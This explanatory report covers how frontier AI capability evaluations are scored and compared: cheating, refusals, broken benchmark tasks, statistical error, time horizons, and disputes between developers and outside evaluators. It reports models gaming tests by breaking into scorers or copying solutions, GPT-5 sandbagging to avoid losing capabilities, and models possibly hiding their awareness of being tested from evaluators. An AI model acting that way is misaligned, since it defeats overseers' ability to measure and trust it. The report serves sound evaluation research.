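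In both cases, evaluators should ask whether the shortcut would be available where the harm would occur. If it would, the run is evidence of the dangerous capability, although perhaps not of the skill the task was meant to test. Suppose a model is supposed to find a flaw in a web server but instead breaks into the scoring program and steals the answer. Evaluators could fail it on the web-server task and report the break-in separately.

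However, they shouldn't treat the failure as evidence that the model can't attack web servers. Because METR's strict rule gives no credit for shortcuts, it is cautious for claiming that a model has an ability, but not for ruling one out.

Closing the loophole and running the task again gives better evidence than any scoring rule, because the model then has to make an honest attempt. Clearer instructions may also help. METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, and IT Brew reports that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. If another run isn't possible, the evaluator should publish two scores, one counting cheating as success and the other counting it as failure. If the cut-off lies between the two scores, the test doesn't show whether the model reaches it.

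Evaluators can't apply a standard discount for cheating because the rate varies by model and test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the rate was 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew. Sol had the highest rate METR had found for a public model in that harness, but in AISI's cyber tests it attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15%. METR and AISI used different tasks and may have defined cheating differently.

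### Counting refusals as correct answers

Testing a helpful-only model is the best way to deal with refusals, but evaluators sometimes have only the scores of a model that refused. In that case, OpenAI reports two scores for its multiple-choice test of tacit laboratory knowledge, which is one of its indicators for the High threshold in biology. One is the original score, and the other counts as correct every refusal and every cautious reply that avoids a full answer.

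GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the first count and 83.8% on the second, against a cut-off of 80%. The difference suggests that it withheld a full answer to about 19% of the questions. Excluding those questions would give a score of almost exactly 80% (65 ÷ 81.2). The same answers could therefore fall below, at or above the cut-off, depending on which of the three rules is used.

Counting refusals as correct overstates what the model knows, since it would surely have got some of those questions wrong, but it is useful for ruling out a capability. If the score is still below the cut-off, the model would also have scored below it had it answered every question. If the score is above the cut-off only when refusals count as correct, the developer needs to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

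Leaving refusals out of a score can make it depend on very few questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its biology tests. On the questions they answered, both did better than a newer model SecureBio was evaluating. At a 90% refusal rate, that comparison would depend on only a tenth of the test.

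### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

A model can also lose or gain credit because the task is faulty. SWE-bench Pro is a widely used coding benchmark in which a model writes the code for a change to a real software project and hidden tests check it. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, whose problems were increasingly contaminated, meaning that models might have seen them in training. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI tracks and forecasts progress in coding as part of its Preparedness Framework.

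OpenAI later audited the replacement and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially faulty. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five software engineers reviewed every flagged task. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so the number of broken tasks found depends on who checks them.

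Three of the four types of fault mostly lower scores. Some tests require details missing from the instructions, some instructions leave out requirements that a programmer couldn't guess, and other instructions point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth type, tests too weak to catch incomplete work, raises scores. The engineers called this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%.

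Correcting the score requires the results for each task. The best models had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks out of 731. Suppose evaluators remove the 200 tasks found to be broken in the first count, leaving 531. If all of a model's failures were on broken tasks, its corrected score would be 100%. If it had passed every broken task, its corrected score would be 387 out of 531, or 73%. These are the extremes, but a decision-maker with a cut-off of 85% couldn't tell from the original score whether the model was above or below it.

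The original score also looks suspiciously high. By the first count, about 23% of the tasks had faults that tend to cause correct work to be rejected. A model that failed all of these couldn't have scored above 77%, so the best models must have passed some of them. They may have guessed the missing details or known the original solution. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

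Broken tasks have affected tests for the self-improvement threshold too. OpenAI included OPQA in its evaluation of GPT-5.5 but dropped it when evaluating Sol, partly because some of the test's problems were impossible to solve under test conditions. An impossible problem lowers every model's score, which makes a model look further from the threshold than it is.

### When a failure might be deliberate

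Evaluators can't correct for sandbagging after a test, because a deliberate failure looks like an honest one. If a model can solve 60% of the tasks but fails a quarter of those on purpose, it scores 45%, and evaluators can't tell from the score that 15 points are missing. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 sandbagged in some tests to avoid losing capabilities.

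GPT-5.5 did not do so when Apollo gave it a similar reason. OpenAI reports that the model's accuracy was 100% in two versions of the test and 99.6% in a third. However, 52% of the samples showed signs that the model suspected an alignment test. The comparison samples showed no such signs, so the scenario itself seems to have caused them.

The accuracy was too high for openly expressed suspicion to fully explain this good behaviour. If the 52% and the 99.6% describe the same samples, the model was right in about 99% of the samples without signs of suspicion, even if all its wrong answers were among them. These numbers can't rule out that the model was suspicious without showing it.

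The results for Sol are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Sol's accuracy also did not drop when Apollo gave it an incentive to answer incorrectly. Across Apollo's tests, Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. In one sandbagging test, it was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. OpenAI cautions that a lower rate of mentioning evaluations could mean either that the model is less aware of them or that its awareness is harder for evaluators to see.

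METR saw "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment, which makes the first explanation harder to accept. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calls the combination of frequent cheating and rarely voiced awareness "unnerving". METR took some reassurance from how easy Sol's cheating was to spot. It says it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

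OpenAI suggests that evaluators can treat a test much like a contaminated one if the model openly reasons about how it will be graded. That is sensible as a warning about the result, but deleting those samples would be a mistake. The samples in which the model hid its suspicion of being tested would remain, so a model that was better at hiding it would appear more trustworthy. Evaluators can instead compare accuracy on samples with and without signs of suspicion, and investigate any large gap.

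This comparison depends on models writing down what they are thinking. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions to alter their written reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4%. These rates are low enough that reading the reasoning is still useful, but OpenAI is investigating why the rate rose.

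Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to meet the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires both elicitation that minimises the risk of sandbagging and safety margins that allow for uncertainty in the assessment, according to Apollo Research (2026). Training the model on similar tasks can help reduce the risk of sandbagging because, unlike a scoring rule, it changes the model's attempts.

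## Allowing for statistical error and saturated tests

Luck affects the measured success rate even after evaluators have decided how to score every run. The tasks they picked may happen to suit the model, and the model may do better or worse on another attempt. A *confidence interval* shows how far luck could have moved the measured rate. If evaluators repeated a test many times with fresh tasks of the same kind and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true success rate.

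### Forty tasks and a cut-off of 20%

Suppose a developer's cut-off is a success rate of 20% and the model attempts each of 40 tasks once. It reaches the cut-off if it solves at least 8. A model with a true success rate of 25% will solve 10 on average, but about 18% of the time it will solve 7 or fewer and wrongly fall below the cut-off. With 400 tasks, the chance of this error falls below 1%.

Now suppose that a model solves 4 of the 40. Its score is 10%, half the cut-off. To rule out a true rate as high as the cut-off, a developer needs the one-sided 95% upper bound to be below it. This bound is the true rate at which a model would score this low or lower only 5% of the time. For 4 out of 40, it is about 21%, so the result doesn't rule out a true rate of 20%.

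With 3 successes, the upper bound would be about 18%, and the developer could rule out that the model had reached the cut-off. The model would have to solve at least 13 for the developer to show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 20%. Any result from 4 to 12 would be inconclusive.

Small tests also make it hard to clear a model that really is below the cut-off. To be cleared, a model can solve at most 3 of the 40 tasks, and a model with a true rate of 10% would stay within that limit only 42% of the time. With 200 tasks, the limit would be 30, and the same model would stay within it about 99% of the time. A developer confident that its model is harmless therefore has good reason to pay for a larger test.

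These calculations account only for random error. If a weak harness or a low token budget holds the model back, the interval will be centred too low, and adding tasks will narrow it without correcting this.

### A model exactly at the cut-off

A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would reach the cut-off 56% of the time with 40 tasks, 52% with 400 and 51% with 4,000. More tasks bring the scores closer to the true rate, but about half the scores still fall below the cut-off.

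*Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves a similar result for manufacturing. Factories often approve a process if an index of its precision, estimated from a sample of parts, reaches a fixed value such as 1.33. If the true index is exactly at that value, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. The proof's main assumption, that estimates are roughly normally distributed around the true value, also holds for AI success rates over many independent tasks.

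A larger sample narrows the range of true rates at which the verdict is close to a coin toss. Halving that range takes four times as many tasks, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. At a true rate of 20%, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is 6.3 points with 40 tasks and 3.2 with 160. As scores rise from one generation to the next, some models will probably land within a few points of the cut-off, so the decision rule needs a margin, or guard band.

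### Why repeated attempts don't replace tasks

Running a task again takes less work than writing a new one, so evaluators often run each task several times. This reduces the error from chance differences between attempts, but not the error from the choice of tasks. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Further attempts at the two-thirds with consistent results would have added almost no information.

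For *N* tasks with *K* attempts each, the standard error is:

SE = √(*B* ÷ *N* + *W* ÷ (*N* × *K*))

*B* is the variance in success rates between tasks, and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts shrink only the second term. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third, *B* would be about 0.167 and *W* about 0.083, which gives these errors:

| Test | Total runs | Standard error in points |
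|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks, 1 attempt each | 40 | 7.9 |
| 40 tasks, 6 attempts each | 240 | 6.7 |
| 40 tasks, unlimited attempts | No limit | 6.5 |
| 240 tasks, 1 attempt each | 240 | 3.2 |

Treating 240 attempts at 40 tasks as 240 independent results would give an error of 3.2 points, less than half the real error. Repeating a task is still useful when the task matters in itself, such as a realistic simulated attack, or when an attacker could keep trying until one attempt works.

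Similar tasks cause a milder form of the same problem. METR's suite of about 230 tasks contains only about 80 families of related tasks. METR calculates intervals with a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which draws families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the result. METR repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It also gives tasks in larger families less weight, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

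### From success rates to a time horizon

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. If a task takes a skilled person time *t*, the predicted chance of success is:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

The fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed results most likely. The 50% time horizon is *h*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

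Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. It would exceed a 4-hour cut-off at the 50% success rate but not at 80%, so a rule that uses a time horizon has to specify the success rate.

The curve also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for a model. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score depends on an assumption about what ability is, and that evaluators should state theirs. In *item response theory*, for example, a statistical model estimates each task's difficulty from the test results themselves. Two models that solve the same number of tasks can then receive different ability estimates, depending on which tasks they solved.

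In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting: a penalty on steep slopes had made every curve slightly too flat and raised the 50% horizons of strong models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A model with a reported horizon of 15 hours could therefore have dropped to 12, below a 14-hour cut-off, without being retested.

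METR then tried other defensible choices. Their effects were largest for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time:

| Analysis | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 | Against a hypothetical 8-hour cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 11 h 59 min | Above |
| Same curve, with every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | About 9 h | Above |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | Below |
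| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | Below |
| Private tasks and the correction for task lengths | 5 h 20 min | Below |

In the second row, surprisingly, giving the model extra successes lowers its horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop more steeply and reach 50% at a shorter length.

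Excluding public tasks is a sensible precaution, since models may have seen them in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Excluding them lowered the horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of four research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5.

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. It relies mostly on estimates for the longest tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that, as of January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The longest listed times are more likely than others to be overestimates, which inflates the best models' horizons. To correct for this, METR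 added more random error to the task lengths, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. It thinks the correction could reduce the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 60%.

The estimates from METR's reasonable alternatives generally stayed within its published intervals because those intervals are so wide. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of 2 in either direction. One of the measure's main authors had already warned in a January note that many people overstate its precision (METR, 2026). If a cut-off lies within a factor of 2 of the estimate, the time horizon alone is a poor basis for determining whether a model has reached it.

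Comparisons between models are more reliable than their separate intervals suggest. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon an interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which includes GPT-5's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes. But the two models attempted largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy selection would have raised both estimates. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, both estimates rose by about 28%, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's going from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The ratio between them barely changed, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have crossed a fixed cut-off of 3 hours.

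### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A *saturated* test, one that the best models solve almost completely, can't measure how far a model's abilities exceed the test's hardest tasks.

METR looked for this limit in 2025 by imagining a composite agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. The composite agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without potentially faulty tasks. METR later expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this lowered the top of the interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But in its February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) called the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

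Claude Mythos Preview then reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR estimated the model's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. The interval spans about 2.7 doublings, or nearly 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. When METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart in May, it included a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

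Such a result can still help determine whether a model has passed a low cut-off. The interval's lower end is just above 8 hours, so the result supports the conclusion that Mythos Preview had passed an 8-hour cut-off. But it can't rule out a horizon of 40 hours. As a test saturates, it first stops being useful for showing that a model is *below* a high threshold.

AISI's cyber tests had the same problem. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the low token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. If a model succeeds at nearly every task length, the curve fits better as the predicted drop in success moves to longer tasks, so there may be no finite best estimate of the horizon.

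A perfect score on six tasks is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. A model that solves only 61% of similar tasks would solve all six about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't establish even an 80% success rate on tasks of that length.

### Building harder tests

The obvious remedy for saturated tests is to write longer and harder tasks. METR did this in its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues. AISI plans new cyber ranges and active defences, which would also make its tests more realistic. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

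Calibrating longer tasks takes a lot of human time. Timing three people on each of 30 week-long tasks would take about 3,600 hours, roughly two years of one person's work. Evaluators will be tempted to estimate completion times instead, but such estimates are often wrong by a large factor. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a suite that could measure horizons four times as long would last only about eight months.

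The update's judgement tasks are far from saturated. In one, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. But a task that every model fails, such as designing a useful evaluation, can't show which model is closest to succeeding. Partial marks would help if human graders agree on them.

### Learning more from tasks that models already solve

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, tries to get more information out of the old tasks. Two models can reach the same right answer in very different ways, so the researchers asked whether the transcripts of correct solutions could be used to predict how models would do on harder tasks.

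Using results from past models, the researchers counted a task as saturated if the three best models of the previous six months had all solved it. An AI judge then read pairs of correct solutions to the same task and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers used its choices between older models, whose abilities they had already measured, to work out how those choices related to real differences in ability. They used this relationship to place each new model on the same scale, then checked the prediction against the model's results on the harder tasks.

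Across 16 models and four fields, the method's average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the older models' average ability. The researchers report this as a 5.3-fold improvement, but squaring the errors makes the gain look larger, since the typical miss fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5. The method worked best in coding, where the typical miss was a little over a third of a unit and the strongest and weakest models of early 2026 were about one unit apart. That is accurate enough to estimate roughly where a model stands, but not to tell which side of a cut-off a nearby model falls on.

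Pairwise judging beat the baseline significantly in coding and cybersecurity but not in mathematics or science. In coding, it also did better than the baseline on all six closed models tested, even without access to their hidden reasoning. Its error didn't grow noticeably as new models moved further beyond the best older ones. Judging six months' worth of models cost only $55 to $105.

The method's worst failure was to underestimate the first reasoning models, which is the more dangerous kind of error. When these models appeared in early 2025, judges from late 2024 put their mathematical ability 2.1 to 3 units too low, an error larger than the gap between the best and worst models of the previous six months. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts only halved the squared error. A developer using this method could therefore miss the kind of sudden advance it most needs to detect.

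Stricter definitions of saturation also weakened the results. The squared error was 19% of the baseline's with the original definition, but 49% when the researchers kept only the tasks that every older and newer model had solved. That subset is closer to a truly saturated test, where the improvement would be about twofold. Predictions were also worse with old comparison models. For science in early 2026, the error rose from 0.25 with models from late 2025 to 10.39 with models from 2023.

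The judges may partly reward the appearance of skill. In one physics example, the judge preferred the solution with a longer derivation and overlooked a mistake in it. A model might hide its ability from such a judge by writing clumsy but correct solutions, though the study didn't test this. A high rating is a sensible reason to study a model more closely, but a low rating is weak grounds for cancelling such a study.

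## When two evaluators get different results

A confidence interval doesn't show what another evaluator would measure with a different protocol. Two evaluators can therefore give the same model the same questions and publish intervals that don't come close to overlapping.

### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. They wanted to compare methods rather than learn about the model, which is now long out of date, although they conceded that the tests were probably saturated. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results.

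On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Yet Singapore measured 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted final answers in different ways and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. This correction would have moved the model above a 90% cut-off.

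The second disagreement had a different cause. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer. The teams reported an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall *R* (how much of the right answer it gives) as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). They chose their prompts separately, to see how much the prompts mattered:

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score | Against a hypothetical cut-off of 80 |
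|---|---|---|---|
| US | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Above |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 | Below |
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Below |

From its own result alone, the US team would have been confident that the model was above the cut-off, because the score is 2.7 points over, nine times the reported error. The UK team would have been even more confident that the model was below it. The two scores are 9.4 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²), or 0.5 points. The reported errors are too small to explain this gap because they cover only chance variation within each team's protocol, not the choice of prompt. The standard deviation of the three scores is about 4.7 points, more than ten times either reported error.

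Averaging the three scores would put the model at 78, below the cut-off, and hide what it could do with the US prompt. But the US team had spent extra time tuning that prompt for this benchmark, so someone who needed to know how well the model reads in general would want to try it on other texts.

### What the later exercises found about method

The institutes repeated the experiment twice. The second exercise, described in the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, in which doubling the token budget made almost no difference, tested agents. Its results first appeared in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), and the full report followed in January 2026.

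This time the teams in the cyber part agreed beforehand on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a fixed *temperature*, the setting for how random a model's choices are. Each team then varied some of the settings. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these changes had little effect, which surprised the teams. The choice of benchmark mattered most. One of the two models, called Model E in the report, solved 67.5% of the tasks in Intercode and 10.5% of those in Cybench. Both benchmarks are sets of hacking challenges, so two evaluators could align every setting and still reach opposite conclusions about a model's "cyber capability" if they chose different benchmarks.

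Even some of the smaller effects would be enough to reverse a close verdict. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Model E's Intercode score from 67.5% to 62%, although a prompt of that kind had produced the best SQuAD score in 2024. About half of the Intercode tasks also had mixed results over ten attempts, so an evaluator who counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds will report a much higher score than one who averages the attempts.

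UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, adds that the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Two teams running the same tasks on different machines could get different results for this reason alone.

In the other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, language models judged whether agents had behaved safely. One judge disagreed with the human graders in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and in most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans. The human graders passed about 40% of agents' attempts in English. If a judge disagreed with them on 23% of those attempts and was more lenient every time, it would pass about 63%.

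The two published accounts also contradict each other. According to UK AISI's summary, Model F's accuracy fell as the temperature rose and Model E was largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues report nearly the reverse, with the decline in Model E. Perhaps somebody swapped the labels. A later evaluator would need the original logs to find out which account is right. If they relied on the wrong one, they would adjust the temperature for the wrong model.

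In July 2026, the network of institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, as announced in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). To make results comparable, the guidance covers how evaluators generate a model's answers and how they score them, both of which were involved in the GSM8K discrepancy.

### The nearest thing to a public dispute

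There seems to be no public case in which a developer and an outside evaluator reached opposite conclusions about whether a model had crossed a framework's capability threshold. The closest is METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

The report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from research automated by Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model was very low. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of even its entry-level researchers. But models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so this claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

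In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended a larger survey with different framing and more detailed answer options. The sample of 16 was so small that even if Anthropic had picked people at random and all of them had given the same answer, as many as 17% of its researchers could have held another view (the one-sided 95% bound).

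METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic released the model. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of those fields.

The two organisations agreed on the conclusion but not on whether Anthropic had shown enough to support it. That disagreement is serious because the framework calls for "a strong argument". METR's reassurance also came too late to help with the original decision. Months of public use are useful evidence about a released model, but a developer doesn't have that evidence when deciding whether to release a new model or use it internally.

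### Why other disputes may stay hidden

The simplest explanation for the lack of open disputes is that outside evaluators usually agree with developers. METR, for example, agreed that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level. But several features of the field would keep disagreements from becoming public even if they were common.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that 68% of 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards were internal. When a developer and an outside evaluator both test a model, readers often can't tell whether they measured the same thing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. Each included useful details that the other two left out.

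Contracts can also keep a disagreement private. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings on Sol. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the research lab Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models under an agreement announced in November 2026.

Finally, developers seldom answer outsiders' findings in public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and found 179 results that met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count as responding, a company had to describe a particular measure and say which finding had prompted it, so one that quietly fixed a problem would not count. Still, an outsider whose finding gets no public answer can't tell whether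 the developer disputes it, accepts it or hasn't read it.

### How to reconcile two results

Suppose a developer measures a success rate of 14% on 100 hacking tasks, an outside evaluator measures 26% on the same tasks, and the cut-off is 20%. They should first check whether luck could explain the gap. Because they used the same tasks, they can compare results task by task. Say the model solved 12 tasks in both tests, another 2 only in the developer's test, and another 14 only in the evaluator's. If the two protocols were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 2 to 14 would happen about 0.4% of the time, so luck would be an unlikely explanation.

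The next step is to confirm that both evaluators tested the same system. Two systems can share a model name, because developers test several versions of a model before release, with different levels of reasoning effort and different safeguards. OpenAI recommends that reports record the exact system, including its tools, harness and budget.

The two sides can then exchange logs and score each other's runs. This takes little compute because nobody has to run the model again, and it would reveal a difference in how they extract answers. If the developer's scorer gives 14% on the developer's logs and the evaluator's scorer gives 20% on the same logs, scoring accounts for six points, or half, of the gap between their results. The best transcripts to read first are from tasks where only one side succeeded.

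If the gap remains, each side should run the other's protocol. The results might look like this:

| | Developer's protocol | Evaluator's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's team | 14% | 25% |
| Evaluator's team | 15% | 26% |

Here the difference in protocols accounts for nearly all of the gap, because each team can reproduce the other's result. If the evaluator's team had still measured 26% with the developer's protocol, the cause would be something the written protocol doesn't cover, such as a different version of the model, a fault on one team's machines or an unrecorded setting.

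To find out which part of the protocol matters, the teams have to change one choice at a time, but the separate effects may not add up to the full difference. Suppose the evaluator's larger token budget alone raises the developer's score from 14% to 17%, and the evaluator's harness alone raises it to 18%. Those gains are 3 and 4 points, but making both changes raises the score by 12. The other 5 points appear only with both changes, perhaps because the better harness keeps the model working long enough to use the extra tokens. A developer that tried each change alone would find the model below the cut-off both times.

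Once the teams know the cause, they can separate mistakes from differences of purpose. If a team's software cut off a reply or the team tested the wrong version, it should correct its score and publish the original next to the corrected one. But if the developer used a fixed harness to compare its models over time and the evaluator used the strongest harness it could build, neither score needs correcting. The teams should publish both scores and say what each one measures.

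Evaluators who get different results may stop looking for mistakes once their scores match. In 2024, Singapore's GSM8K result ended up within 0.2 points of the American one, which is reassuring, but the comparison would not have revealed a fault that both teams shared. The institutes therefore discussed registering the design of a test in advance. It also helps to examine the logs behind both scores equally carefully, even if everyone finds one score plausible.

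None of this works if one side has deleted its records. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should be able to find out months later whether a faulty configuration affected their test. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic still had enough records to review more than 141,000 cyber evaluation runs, and it found three cases in which a model had reached real systems.

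Some material, such as questions about weapons or methods for breaking safeguards, is too dangerous to share freely. The Canadian institute's approach is to publish a test's purpose and method but withhold the sensitive details. According to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), evaluators need to share enough for others to interpret a result accurately and judge its limits. Two evaluators who can't exchange dangerous questions could still exchange their harnesses and scoring software, and each could run the other's tools on its own questions.

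### Whose result counts

Under the frameworks discussed here, the developer makes the determination. It may use an outside result as evidence, but the outside evaluator has no vote. Industry guidance is similar. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes internal teams as carrying out the assessments and recommends outside ones "where appropriate", to confirm the developer's claims or add expertise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

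The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice commits companies that sign it to good elicitation and safety margins, and to using qualified independent evaluators for their most capable models. A company can go without the independent evaluators if its model resembles one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them.

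The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model when the developer's documents aren't sufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also fine the developer or require it to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. A developer can't settle a dispute with the Commission by calling its own lower score the official one. The Commission's AI Office has some experience with this kind of testing, as one of the three members that ran the cyber tests in the joint exercise on agents.

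American law gives outside evaluators a much smaller role. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their catastrophic risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. According to NPR, no law made outside evaluation mandatory as of late September 2026. Fathom, a nonprofit, has been pushing for legislation on "independent verification organizations" that would check developers' work.

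Requiring audits by law might not resolve a dispute over scores. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its framework could approve a test with a weak harness, because the framework doesn't say which harness to use. To settle the dispute, the auditor would need to judge the protocol or rerun the test.

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Each company still decides what to do about an unwelcome result.

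If no rule says whose result counts, a developer could adopt one based on the protocol rather than on who ran the evaluation. When two teams have used the same protocol, the developer should combine their runs. When they have used different protocols and both results are valid, the higher score should count, as with two harnesses. Outside evaluators usually have less time and access than the developer's own staff, so a higher score from them deserves particular attention. A lower outside score is weak support for the developer, because those limits could have caused it.

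### The incentive to favour the lower score

Crossing a threshold can delay a release and oblige a developer to pay for better security, so a developer with two different results has a reason to prefer the lower one. It can act on that preference without falsifying anything, for example by commissioning several evaluations and emphasising the one most favourable to it.

In the earlier example of a 40-task test, a model with a true success rate of 25% had an 18% chance of scoring below the 20% cut-off. If three evaluators each test it on their own 40 tasks and the developer relies on the lowest score, that chance rises to about 45%.

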